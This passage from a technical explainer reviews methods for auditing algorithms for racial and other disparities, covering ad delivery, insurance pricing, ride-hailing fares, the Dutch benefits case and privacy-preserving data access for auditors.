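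Auditors have also used voter files to check a platform's remedies. Facebook's "Lookalike" tool finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list. The company later introduced a version that didn't use gender as an input. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested both in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), using lists with different proportions of men. Both versions produced audiences that reflected the gender balance of the original list, so the change hadn't removed gender's influence.

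All these results describe only registered voters whom the platform could match to an account.

### When the voters' race is only an estimate

In states whose voter files don't record race, auditors could estimate it with BISG. They would have to use thresholding, because each person has to go on one list or another, and the platform reports only totals. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) studies how this affects the results. With a cut-off of 50%, about 47% of the people BISG labelled Black in a sample of North Carolina voters were white.

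Errors in estimated race labels can hide a skew in who sees an ad. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of the people labelled Black are really white, and 15% of those labelled white are really Black. The platform shows a job ad to 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of white users, and shows a neutral ad to 10% of both. With two correctly labelled lists of 5,000 people each, 43.5% of the job ad's viewers would be Black, compared with 50% for the neutral ad, a skew of 6.5 points. With the estimated labels, the job ad reaches 10% of the "Black" list and 10.9% of the "white" list, so the measured skew is only 2.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with about 1,000 viewers per ad.

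Imana and colleagues prove that labelling errors always shrink the measured skew and never create one where none exists. The proof assumes that the platform treats mislabelled people like other members of their true group, which may not hold. BISG tends to mislabel white people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and an algorithm that responds to location could treat them like their Black neighbours, much as in the car insurance study by Xin and colleagues.

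To correct the skew, the researchers use the known error rates to work backwards. If x and y are the shares of Black and white users who saw the job ad, then

0.5x + 0.5y = 10%

0.15x + 0.85y = 10.9%

The solution is approximately x = 8.7% and y = 11.3%, the true rates. The method then estimates how many viewers of each ad were really Black or white and compares the two ads again. In the example, the skew rises to about 5.5 points, which now passes the usual test of statistical significance. (It is less than 6.5 because the two lists together contain more white people than Black people.)

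In simulations with 10,000 people, an auditor who ignored labelling errors would have missed a skew that reduced delivery to Black users by about 8% to 26%. The corrected method detected it. With larger lists or a higher cut-off, the auditor would have missed less.

The correction is riskier than these results suggest. It enlarges random variation along with any real skew, so it would turn a 2.2-point difference into 5.5 points even if the difference were due to chance. If the auditor tests the corrected counts as ordinary counts, the false alarm rate will exceed the stated 5%. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method accounts for the expected labelling error but not its variability. An auditor can use the corrected figure to estimate the size of the skew, but should calculate the margin of error from the original counts and carry that margin through the correction equations.

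### Checking Meta's remedy from outside

Ad audits helped lead the US Justice Department to sue Meta, Facebook's parent company. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to adjust how it delivers housing ads, and it later extended the change to job and credit ads. For each ad, Meta compares the racial mix of the ad's views with the mix of all ad views among the users the ad could have reached. The settlement's measure, variance, is the share of views that would have to move between groups to make the two mixes match. If the mixes are 40–60 and 50–50, the variance is 10%.

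Meta must keep variance by race at or below 10% for 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. It estimates race with BISG, using the same 50% cut-off as the North Carolina simulations, so an ad that meets the target on estimated race could still miss it on actual race.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the change by running pairs of identical ads, one with the adjustment and one without. The adjustment reduced variance, but the adjusted ads reached fewer people for the same budget, which partly defeated the purpose of widening access to housing and jobs. The measure doesn't reflect the lower reach because it counts views, and showing an ad repeatedly to the same people can improve the balance without reaching anyone new.

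The settlement's official reviewer, which Meta pays, checks the company's calculations using aggregate data that Meta supplies. The reviewer runs no test ads and receives no information on costs, so its reports could not have revealed the problem.

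## Drawing conclusions from aggregate figures alone

Some auditors can neither obtain records nor query the system, but they can still find totals. The health insurer in the earlier example publishes only how many people in each state it flags for diabetes risk. With official disease figures, an auditor can sometimes prove that the system's error rates differ between states. It is much harder to draw conclusions about people, such as the members of a racial group.

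### Why two percentages can rule out equal error rates

The share of a group whom the system flags depends on its true positive rate, among people with the condition, and its false positive rate, among everyone else:

Share flagged = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

where the base rate is the share of the group with the condition. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have diabetes, and the system flags 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. If both error rates were the same in the two groups, the system would flag the same share of each. It doesn't, so at least one of the rates must differ.

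The figures also put a minimum on the number of mistakes. At most 10% of the first group can be flagged correctly, so at least another 10% must be flagged wrongly, or at least one in nine of those without diabetes. The second group's figures could come from a perfect system or from one that misses every case and flags only people without diabetes.

The auditor can't tell which error rate differs between the two groups. The system might find every case in both groups but flag 11% of healthy people in the first and none in the second. Or it might flag 11% of healthy people in both groups but find every case in the first and none in the second.

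### Measuring unfairness as a share of people

*Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) extends this reasoning to any number of groups. The auditor needs each group's share of the population, its base rate and the proportion of its members whom the system flags. The fairness standard is equalised odds, which requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

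They define unfairness as the share of the population that the system treats differently from a common baseline. Suppose the baseline false positive rate is 20% and one region's rate is 40%. That could happen if the system automatically flagged 25% of the region's healthy people and treated the other 75% according to the baseline, because 25% + 75% × 20% = 40%. No smaller share would be enough, so 25% of the region's healthy people count as treated differently. In general, for a region's rate r and a baseline b, the share is

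(r − b) / (1 − b) if r is higher than b

(b − r) / b if r is lower than b

The auditor does the same for miss rates, the share of people with the condition whom the system fails to flag. The unfairness is the total across all regions, weighted by the number of people, using the baseline that makes this total smallest. If the two groups in the diabetes example are the same size, the system must be treating at least 5% of the population differently.

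Because the measure counts people, an auditor can compare it directly with the share of people for whom the system is wrong. But "differently" can mean better or worse, so the figure doesn't show who is at a disadvantage.

The unfairness value can be low for a rare disease even if one group is wrongly diagnosed twice as often as another. With two equal groups and false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the formula gives only about 0.05%, although the paper states that the value would be high in such a case. In their cancer experiments, Sabato and Yom-Tov divide by the number of people with the disease, which makes the values easier to compare.

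If an agency supplies the error rates for each region, the auditor can calculate the unfairness exactly. Totals alone give only a lower bound.

### Combining unfairness and error

The same totals can fit an unfair system that is mostly right and a fair one that is often wrong. Sabato and Yom-Tov illustrate this with two regions of equal size:

| | Have the condition | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 30% | 50% |
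| Right | 70% | 70% |

The system could be wrong about as few as 10% of people if all its mistakes are false positives in the left region, but it would then treat 10% of the population differently. Alternatively, it could be perfectly fair, with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 35% in both regions, but it would be wrong about 25% of people. The auditor can't tell which description is correct, but can reject a claim that the system is both fair and 90% accurate.

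To handle this trade-off, they define the discrepancy:

Discrepancy = β × unfairness + (1 − β) × error

The auditor chooses β, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much unfairness counts relative to error in a system's discrepancy score. At β = 0.5, the unfair system scores 10% and the fair one 12.5%. At β = 0.75, unfairness counts three times as much as error, and the unfair system still scores 10% while the fair one scores 6.25%. The lower bound is the smallest discrepancy score of any system that fits the totals. It gives the least possible unfairness when β is 1 and the least possible error when β is 0.

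Finding that minimum is manageable because each region has only one unknown, as in the lender's two-by-two tables. Once the auditor fixes a region's false positive rate, its miss rate follows:

Miss rate = 1 − flagged / base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate) / base rate

For a given baseline, the best false positive rate for a region is one of at most four values. Two are the lowest and highest rates that the totals allow. The others match either the baseline's false positive rate or its miss rate.

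The algorithm must then find the best baseline. Sabato and Yom-Tov prove that it is either on a short list of candidates or consistent with the totals of one region. This reduces a two-dimensional search to a series of one-dimensional searches. For cancers with rates around one in a million, a full two-dimensional grid would need about a trillion points.

### What the method finds for the lender

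Suppose the lender publishes approval rates of 50% in district 1 and 80% in district 2, and an outside source shows that 60% and 80% of applicants, respectively, would repay. Equal error rates across the two districts would require a true positive rate of 110%, which is impossible. The lender must therefore treat at least 5% of applicants differently from any common baseline.

The exact unfairness is 8.1%, calculated from the fuller repayment figures used earlier for the true positive rate disparity. The totals alone establish more than half of that. They are less informative about accuracy, showing only that the lender is wrong about at least 5% of applicants, while the true figure is 18%.

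The result depends heavily on the base rates. If only 50% of applicants in district 1 would repay, a lender that made no mistakes would have the same approval rates, and the lower bound would be zero.

It also compares districts, not groups a and b. To compare the groups, the auditor would need the lender's approval rate for each, and could then subtract one rate from the other to get the demographic disparity. The method would add only a bound on how much the error rates differ.

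### How tight the bounds are

Sabato and Yom-Tov tested the method on about 1.1 million records from the 1990 US census, using the state where each person worked as the group. They trained two models for each of 410 prediction tasks and compared the method's lower bound on unfairness with the true value. The median bound was 48% of the true value for linear models and 23% for decision trees. A bound of 5% would thus typically mean a true unfairness of about 10% for a linear model or 22% for a decision tree.

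The researchers also applied the method where nobody knew the true answer. Using Bing searches from the first half of 2019, they labelled people as having a cancer if they had typed phrases such as "diagnosed with" and the cancer's name. They compared the number of people labelled in each state with official cancer rates. As a share of the people with each disease, unfairness between states was at least 12% for breast cancer and 35% for stomach cancer. These figures assume that Bing's users resemble each state's residents, which may not be true if the search engine is more popular in some states or among some age groups.

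The paper also reports a "strong correlation" of 0.5 between a cancer's cost of care and the unfairness of its classifier. With only about ten cancers, a correlation that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

The bounds are often much looser when there are only two groups:

| Dataset and attribute | True unfairness | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 5.10% | 0.52% |
| Adult, race | 4.79% | 0.27% |
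| COMPAS, race | 10.44% | 3.34% |

A fair system has two unknown rates, one for true positives and one for false positives, and each group gives one equation. With two groups, the equations usually have a solution, so the auditor can rule out a fair system only if the solution includes an impossible rate, like the lender's 110%. Each further group adds an equation that the same two rates would have to satisfy. The method therefore works best across many groups, such as states, and worst for two-group comparisons, such as men and women, which are often the ones that matter in a discrimination case. Race in the Adult data is almost a two-group attribute because nearly everyone is Black or white.

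*Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* extends the measure to systems with more than two possible outcomes.

### The ecological fallacy

An auditor commits the ecological fallacy by assuming that a pattern across areas also holds among individuals. The lender's approval rate is 30 points lower in the district where most applicants belong to group b. Yet these decisions would fit its totals exactly:

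| | Group a approved | Group b approved |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 0 of 100 | 250 of 400 |
| District 2 | 300 of 400 | 100 of 100 |
| Both districts | 60% | 70% |

Group b does better overall, even though the district where it is the majority does worse.

Such reversals happen in real data. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, although immigrants were more likely than other residents to be illiterate. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

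Much of the later work on ecological inference tried to recover individual patterns from area totals. In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis proposed calculating the limits that each area's totals impose, which gives the range of −10 to +70 points for the lender. That year Leo Goodman proposed fitting a line across areas, which gives the regression-slope estimate of 50 points. Experts have often used Goodman's method in American voting-rights cases.

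The political scientist Gary King combined the two ideas in 1997. His method models how each group's rate varies from area to area, while keeping every estimate within that area's limits. It needs data from many areas, and the totals can't fully confirm its assumptions about how the rates vary.

None of this is necessary if everyone in an area gets the same result, as with police patrols in Oakland. Car insurance nearly meets this condition. In LBC's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, the Association of British Insurers said that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium if all other rating factors are equal. A surcharge on a postcode therefore applies to all its residents, and the main dispute is whether higher risk explains it.

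### Car insurance in four US states

To test that explanation, journalists at ProPublica and Consumer Reports asked every state for insurance payouts by zip code. Only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes how the team compared these payouts with quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean driving record and excellent credit. Because the customer was the same in every quote, differences between drivers couldn't explain differences in the quotes.

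In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged at least 10% more, on average, in mostly minority zip codes than in equally risky white ones. In California, where regulation is much stricter, 8 of 21 companies did so, and only in the riskiest areas. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* gives an example from Chicago. Geico quoted a driver $409 in a mostly minority zip code where insurers paid out $172 per car each year, but quoted the same driver $338 in a largely white one where insurers paid out $216.

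The Illinois result is weaker than it looks, because much of the gap may be between Chicago and the rest of the state. Insurers must charge the same price for bodily injury cover throughout the city. When ProPublica compared only zip codes within Chicago, most of the gaps shrank or disappeared:

| Company | Minority premium ÷ white premium, Illinois | Same ratio, Chicago only |
|---|---|---|
| Owners Insurance | 1.55 | 1.05 |
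| Allstate Indemnity | 1.42 | 1.02 |
| Progressive Northern | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| State Farm Mutual | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Geico Casualty | 1.16 | 1.10 |

Most insurers that responded denied setting prices by race. California's insurance department called the method flawed, because one company's losses in a zip code can differ from the average for all companies. ProPublica could test this objection only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in California. When ProPublica used those losses, the gap for a Nationwide subsidiary rose from 14% to 21%.

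For several Illinois insurers, including Allstate and Geico, payouts explained no more than 13% of the variation in premiums across minority zip codes. ProPublica took this as a sign that premiums are only weakly related to risk. This could also mean that a zip code's recent payouts are a poor measure of its risk. If minority zip codes are riskier on average, some will have low recent payouts only by chance, and their premiums will look too high.

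The study gives good reason to ask the insurers for their own loss data, but it doesn't prove that they overcharged. An audit without any payout data can show even less. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) found that Black residents were concentrated in the areas with the highest prices, but did not assess whether insurers' past losses justified those prices.

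### Car insurance in England and Wales

The British charity Citizens Advice reported in 2022 that drivers paid at least £280 a year more in postcodes with a high proportion of people of colour. According to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, the charity's researchers collected 649 quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes. The charity said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density couldn't account for the difference. Eight postcodes are too few to separate the effects of those four factors, let alone others that insurers use.

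The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, had far better data. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by FCA researchers Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, analysed 6.1 million policies, using postcodes to match them to census areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. The data included each policy's premium and the insurer's own prediction of its claims costs, but not the customer's ethnicity, which insurers told the FCA they don't collect.

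In Luton, where 43% of residents in the study's figures are from minority ethnic backgrounds, the average premium was £627, almost £300 more than in a comparable all-white area before adjusting for risk. After adjusting for predicted claims, age, type of policy and whether the area was urban, the gap was £28. In Ipswich, where the minority share is 6%, the adjusted gap was £4. The regulator and the charity therefore found similar differences in price but explained them differently.

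The weak point is the use of insurers' own predictions. If their models overstate the risk in minority areas, adjusting for the predictions hides the overcharge. Barakov and colleagues compared predicted claims with actual ones and found that the average difference was roughly constant across most areas, which is evidence against a large bias of this kind. But 53% of the figures for actual claims were missing or zero, and it was often impossible to tell whether a zero meant no claim.

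The remaining £28 could reflect operating costs or risks that the predictions leave out, and the researchers call their analysis descriptive, not causal. The analysis is still much stronger evidence than either set of quotes, because it covers real policies and adjusts for the risk of each one. It doesn't show whether minority customers pay more than white customers in the same area, and the two groups may differ in occupation or other factors that affect the price.

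### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft to publish anonymised records of their trips. Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, started with 100.7 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. They removed shared rides and incomplete records, which left about 68 million. They calculated the average fare per mile for each census tract and used the American Community Survey to compare tracts with different populations.

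Fares per mile were higher in tracts with more non-white residents, by 0.32 standard deviations when combined across the city. The difference was 0.28 for poverty and 0.69 for younger residents, so age was more strongly associated with fares than race was. These figures measure the gap relative to the spread of fares between tracts, so they can't be converted into dollars without knowing that spread.

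*Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas* (Lu, 2020) reported the companies' replies to the study. Lyft said the study didn't appear to account for factors such as the time of day and the purpose of the trip. Uber warned against mistaking correlation for causation and named land use as another factor. The researchers had found no sign of higher demand in minority neighbourhoods, which would have been one possible explanation for the higher prices.

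Trip length also affects the fare per mile. Fares at the time were mostly based on a fixed charge plus rates per mile and per minute, according to *Chicago Ridehail Charts*. If a ride costs $2 plus $1 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $2 per mile and a ten-mile trip costs $1.20 per mile. Neighbourhoods where people take shorter trips would therefore have higher fares per mile even if the price list were the same everywhere. Pandey and Caliskan would still count such a gap as disparate impact, because residents can't control the conditions that determine the fare.

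The data also contain nothing about the riders, who may not live in the tract where their trip starts or ends. If 80% of a tract's residents are non-white but 70% of its riders are white visitors, higher fares there fall mainly on white people. Pandey and Caliskan acknowledge that nobody can infer a rider's race from the neighbourhood. Their study is good evidence that fares differ between neighbourhoods, but much weaker evidence about what Black and white riders pay or why.

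Later data haven't settled the cause. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, trained a model on 81 million ride-hailing trips from 2023 and used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi journeys would have cost as ride-hailing trips. The estimated fare was clearly lower than the taxi fare for about 15% of journeys and clearly higher for less than 1%. They did not compare riders' fares by race or neighbourhood, and they report that they could not separate discrimination from other factors because of missing data. Uber can now set each trip's price individually, using many factors that the city's records don't include.

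## Deciding when to demand better access

For the lender with two districts, public data show only that the disparity is between −10 and +70 points. Four numbers, the approvals and refusals in each group, would give the exact disparity, but they aren't always worth demanding. If the districts were more segregated, the whole range could lie well above zero, and the exact figure might not change the regulator's response. The auditor has a much stronger reason to ask for the numbers when the range includes zero, or when the conclusion depends on whether the lender treats neighbours alike.

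What an auditor should ask for depends on whether the organisation knows which group each person belongs to. Organisations that know this often cite privacy when they refuse to share the data. If an organisation doesn't know, as with most car lenders, even its complete file might leave the auditor with a wide range of possible results.

### Sharing totals without exposing individuals

Exact totals can reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a lender updates its table every day, and one day the only change is one more refusal in group b. Anyone who knows who applied that day learns both the applicant's group and the decision.

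Differential privacy, which the Census Bureau used for its 2020 tables, limits this risk by adding random noise. A method M meets the standard if, for any dataset D, any person x and any set of possible results S,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D without x) in S)

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. In other words, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. With a budget of 0.05, the probability can rise by about 5%. With a budget of 0.5, it can rise by 65%, and with a budget of 10, it can become 22,000 times as large.

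The usual method for a table of counts adds a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε to each cell. At a budget of ε = 0.05, the typical error is about 28 people per cell however many people the table covers, so the noise matters much less in large tables. The next table shows the 95% margin of error the noise would add to the lender's disparity if the approval rates were 74% and 56%.

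| Applicants | Budget of 0.05 | Budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±12 points | ±1.2 points |
| 5,000 | ±2.3 points | ±0.2 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.1 points | ±0.01 points |

Even the largest of these margins leaves a range of 24 points, compared with 80 points from public data.

### Simulating audits with restricted data

Zaccour and colleagues tested how well auditors can measure disparities between racial groups when an organisation limits what it shares. They used one model that predicted reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and another that predicted who had public health insurance among 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They split each dataset at random 100 times, training the model on 70% of the records and auditing it on the other 30%.

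The auditor had one of three levels of access. At the first level, the organisation supplied only a confusion matrix (a table that counts correct and incorrect predictions of each kind) for each group. At the second, the auditor had individual records and could obtain the model's predictions. At the third, the auditor had individual records but no predictions, and had to build a copy of the model from a description of its type and settings.

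The researchers compared each restricted audit with a baseline that used the full audit data. The table shows how often the restricted estimates fell inside the baseline's 95% range, averaged over both datasets and three measures of disparity. The rows on individual records assume the second level of access.

| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the baseline range |
|---|---|
| Confusion matrices for everyone, budget of 0.05 | 84% |
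| Confusion matrices for 1,000 people, budget of 0.05 | 12% |
| Records for 30% of the people | 68% |
| Records without the least important variable | 60% |
| Records without the six least important variables | 26% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% |
| Synthetic records | 4% to 9% |

An estimate outside the baseline range can still lead to the right conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues call noisy confusion matrices reliable when an auditor is unlikely to misjudge whether there is a disparity or whom it harms. They consider the matrices reliable down to a budget of about 0.05 with more than 5,000 people, and down to about 0.5 with 1,000. Even so, with 5,000 people and a budget of 0.05, only 6% to 45% of estimates fell inside the baseline range, depending on the dataset and the size of the disparity.

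Small samples of individual records were more misleading. In the parole data, the model labeled Black people as future reoffenders 7 percentage points more often than white people (a true difference of −0.07). Over 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed the opposite sign. These rates look high, because ordinary sampling error for one fixed model would reverse the sign in about 1% of samples of 1,000 and 5% of samples of 500. The simulations also retrained the model for each split and resampled the data, which adds variation.

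Missing variables cause a different problem, because the auditor may not know they are missing. Estimates became unreliable once two or three of the least important variables were missing from the New York data, or five to seven from the Georgia data. Where the true disparity was large, the estimates shrank towards zero. These errors don't occur if the organisation attaches its predictions to the data before removing the variables, so an auditor who can get either the predictions or the missing variables, but not both, should ask for the predictions.

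Auditing a copy of the model worked about as well as auditing the real predictions for the same number of people, but most of the data went into training the copy. For the parole data, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records to come close to the baseline. The copy also relied on accurate information about the original model, which an uncooperative organisation is unlikely to provide.

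### The Dutch childcare benefit case

Tables of totals can carry legal weight. The Dutch tax authority's benefits office pursued parents harshly over small errors in their childcare benefit claims, and dozens complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that the office had singled them out because of their origin. The Institute explains that even parents who had seen their files couldn't tell what had prompted the checks, so it did its own investigation of the data. Its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022) compared how often the office had selected people of Dutch and foreign origin.

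| Share of benefit recipients | Dutch origin | Foreign origin |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for any of the checks studied, 2014 | 11.0% | 21.4% |
| Selected by the risk algorithm, 2014 | 0.33% | 2.69% |
| Selected for any of the checks studied, 2018 | 18.3% | 23.0% |
| Selected by the risk algorithm, 2018 | 0.16% | 0.91% |

The Institute concluded that these differences justified a presumption of indirect discrimination. According to a letter to parliament from the state secretary for finance (2022), this meant that the benefits office had to prove in each case that it had not broken equal treatment law.

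According to its report, the Institute demanded individual records for everyone who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018, more than half a million people in each year. Its staff analysed the records on the benefits office's premises, using the office's laptops. They compared people by origin and used gender only as a cross-check. Zaccour and colleagues, however, cite the case as an example of an audit that relied only on confusion matrices, and say that it compared gender groups. The published tables aren't confusion matrices, because they don't show which of the selected people had made errors.

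Simple tables were therefore enough as evidence, but the Institute could choose what went into them, while an auditor who receives finished tables has to accept the organisation's categories. Nobody had recorded ethnic origin, so the Institute defined foreign origin from nationality and the date each person received a citizen number. It could also check whether the gap persisted among men, among women, and among users of each type of childcare.

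The state secretary still questioned whether the analysis adequately accounted for the make-up of the population receiving benefits. The state secretary also wrote that the benefits office could not reproduce the analysis because it held no information on ethnicity or origin. The second objection is surprising, since the tax authority had supplied the data and the benefits office had reviewed the code. Some of the data came from another department, which may explain the objection.

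### Why the wrong test population gives the wrong answer

An auditor who can only query a system has to choose whom to test it on. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) prove in *P2NIA* that if the people tested differ from the people the system is used on, the result can be biased by as much as the total variation distance between the two populations. This distance is the largest gap between the shares of the two populations that fall into any one category of people.

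A lending example can illustrate the contrived model used in the proof. Suppose a bank's model approves half of the applicants with a credit history, regardless of group. Among people without one, it approves everyone in group a and nobody in group b. All of the bank's real applicants have a credit history, so the true disparity is zero. If 10% of each group in the auditor's test population have no credit history, the total variation distance between the test population and the real applicants is 10%, and the auditor measures a disparity of 10 points.

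The error can be even larger if the mismatch falls on a small group. If group b is 10% of the population and the test population is wrong about 5% of all people, all of them in group b, then it is wrong about half of that group. The estimate of the group's approval rate could be off by up to 50 percentage points.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tried a more realistic case. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then audited it with data on people from each of the other states. The true disparity between men and women was about 1 point. The auditor's estimates were off by 13 points on average, and the errors with data from Nebraska, Wyoming and four other states were large enough to suggest a serious disparity. An auditor who matched the test population to California's census tables would probably have done better, but would still have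 had to guess how the company's customers differed from other residents.

### Asking the company for a private copy

P2NIA, which stands for Privacy-Preserving Non-Iterative Auditing, avoids the guess by using the company's own population:

1. The auditor tells the company which protected attribute to include and how many records to supply.
2. The company runs its model on part of its own data and attaches the decisions.
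3. It either sets up a method for adding noise to each record or trains a generator that produces synthetic people with similar characteristics.
4. It uses that method to create the requested number of records.
5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the disparity, without ever querying the model.

The simplest version changes some answers at random. For a yes-or-no variable and a privacy budget of 1, the company keeps each person's true value 73% of the time and reverses it otherwise. Nobody can be sure that any one value is true, but the auditor knows the 73% rate and can use it to correct the totals.

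In tests on two sets of census records, P2NIA usually came much closer to the true disparity than a black-box audit did. But the comparison favored P2NIA, because the black-box auditor drew every characteristic at random from its possible values, as if all ages and occupations were equally common. Any auditor with a census table could do better. Most of the results also used a privacy budget of 10, which gives only a very weak privacy guarantee. At smaller budgets the error grew, and on one dataset the two synthetic versions gave unstable results.

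P2NIA also relies on the company's honesty, because the company chooses the records, attaches the decisions and creates the release. Checking the answers against a reference dataset may not help much. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a dataset gives weak protection against answers tailored to the auditor if the company also knows the dataset.

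### Why synthetic data can hide a disparity

The good results for P2NIA seem to contradict those of Zaccour and colleagues, who found synthetic data highly misleading. In their simulations, data from a generator called PrivBayes indicated parity whatever the true disparity was. Data from three other generators captured some of the difference between fair and unfair models but still understated every disparity.

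P2NIA requires its synthetic data generators to preserve the tables that link the protected attribute, the true outcome and the model's decision. The other study used general-purpose generators, which are not required to preserve any particular link and may lose the one the auditor needs.

Suppose the lender's approval rate for group a is 25 points higher in each district, so the true disparity is 34 points. A synthetic data generator that preserves the tables of groups by district and decisions by district, but not the link between group and decision, gives both groups in a district the same approval rate. Its synthetic applicants have a disparity of 18 points, the same as the weighted estimate from public data, so the auditor learns nothing new from these individual-level records. If the generator also loses the link between district and decision, the synthetic disparity is zero.

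Synthetic data may also represent some groups less accurately than others. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) points out that a generator may be flexible enough to describe one group's patterns but not another's, and that statistics for a small group have larger sampling errors. Noise added for privacy also tends to obscure more of the signal in small groups, though its overall effect is hard to predict. Training a separate generator for each group can help when a single generator doesn't fit them all, but leaves each generator with less data.

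*Where to Intervene?* (2026) notes that synthetic records aren't automatically private, so the company still has to add noise or some other protection. If the auditor wants only the disparity, a noisy table of decisions by group is simpler and safer. P2NIA's synthetic records get the disparity right because they preserve that table. They are worth the extra work only if the auditor also needs other relationships in the data, and the company should then list the ones it has preserved.

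### When the organisation doesn't know anyone's group

None of this helps with a car lender that has never recorded race until someone finds out which group each person belongs to. The simulations and P2NIA both assume that the protected attribute is already in the data, and Zaccour and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where nobody collects it.

The obvious way to learn applicants' groups is to ask them, but those who reply may not be representative. Suppose again that the lender approves 82% of group a and 48% of group b, and that 60% of approved applicants answer a survey but only 20% of refused applicants do. Among those who answer, the approval rates are 93% and 73%, so the disparity looks like 20 points instead of 34. The lender knows everyone's decision, so the auditor can correct this by giving more weight to the refused applicants who answered. The correction fails if willingness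 to answer also depends on group; for example, if only 10% of refused applicants in group b reply, the corrected disparity is still about 20 points.

People may be more willing to answer if the lender never sees their replies. A trusted third party, such as a regulator or a charity, can hold the survey answers, match them to the lender's decisions and release only totals. Zaccour and colleagues suggest that this might ease the conflict between privacy and reliability, but they did not test it. The third party would still hold a file of names, groups and decisions that somebody could leak or steal.

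Encrypted matching removes the need for that file. In one simple version, a survey firm codes each member of group b as 1 and everyone else as 0. It then splits each code into two random-looking numbers, one for the lender and one for an independent body. For a member of group b, the numbers could be 637 and 364. They add up to 1,001, and the parties keep only the last three digits, which give 1. For someone in group a, the numbers could be 212 and 788, which add up to 1,000 and give 0.

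The lender tells the independent body which applicants it approved, using reference numbers instead of names. Each side adds up its own numbers for those applicants, and they combine their totals. The last three digits of the combined total are the number of approved applicants from group b. The lender has seen only random numbers, and the independent body has seen decisions but no names or groups. But if the two sides compared their lists, they could work out everyone's group. They could also learn one person's group by repeating the calculation without that person, so they should limit the number of calculations or add noise to the results.

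Computer scientists call this kind of calculation secure multi-party computation. It keeps the answers private, but the people who reply may still be unrepresentative.

Companies have tried related tools. In a 2024 audit of the recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, outside researchers sent their analyses to the companies and got back differentially private totals. Zaccour and colleagues see the audit as evidence that the approach can work if the company cooperates and the auditor has enough freedom in what to ask.

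### Do public-data methods let companies off the hook?

Supporters of public-data methods can point to the study of US tax audits. An auditor who insisted on complete records would have waited for data on race that the IRS didn't have, but estimates revealed a disparity that the agency later confirmed. Car lenders may also go untested if auditors don't use estimates.

Critics reply that workarounds leave auditors open to attacks on their methods. When ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS in 2016, the company behind the tool and several academics attacked its methods. Later researchers suspected that ProPublica's data lacked some of the tool's inputs, and Zaccour and colleagues found that missing inputs can be enough to distort a result. They argue that such disputes are largely due to low access. Organisations can also wait and disclose nothing more. The British government dropped a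 visa algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge over bias, but never released further information about it.

*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a plain-language summary by the same researchers, says that privacy concerns "should not be used as an excuse" for withholding data. It argues that published totals should be a minimum requirement, in addition to auditors' access to individual records. Totals can reveal a disparity but rarely show its cause.

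The critics are right about the value of access, and the tax study supports them more than it first appears to. The researchers had the confidential tax returns and used outside data only to fill in taxpayers' race. Without the returns, they could not have investigated what caused the disparity.

The claim that public-data methods excuse companies from disclosure has less support. In the tax and Dutch student grant cases, official figures or admissions came after rough estimates. The simulations don't settle the matter either, because they didn't include proxies. Zaccour and colleagues cite a proof by Kallus and colleagues as showing that proxies are unreliable, but the proof applies only to single-figure estimates. It doesn't rule out ranges that reflect the uncertainty, or estimates that the auditor has checked against people whose group is known.

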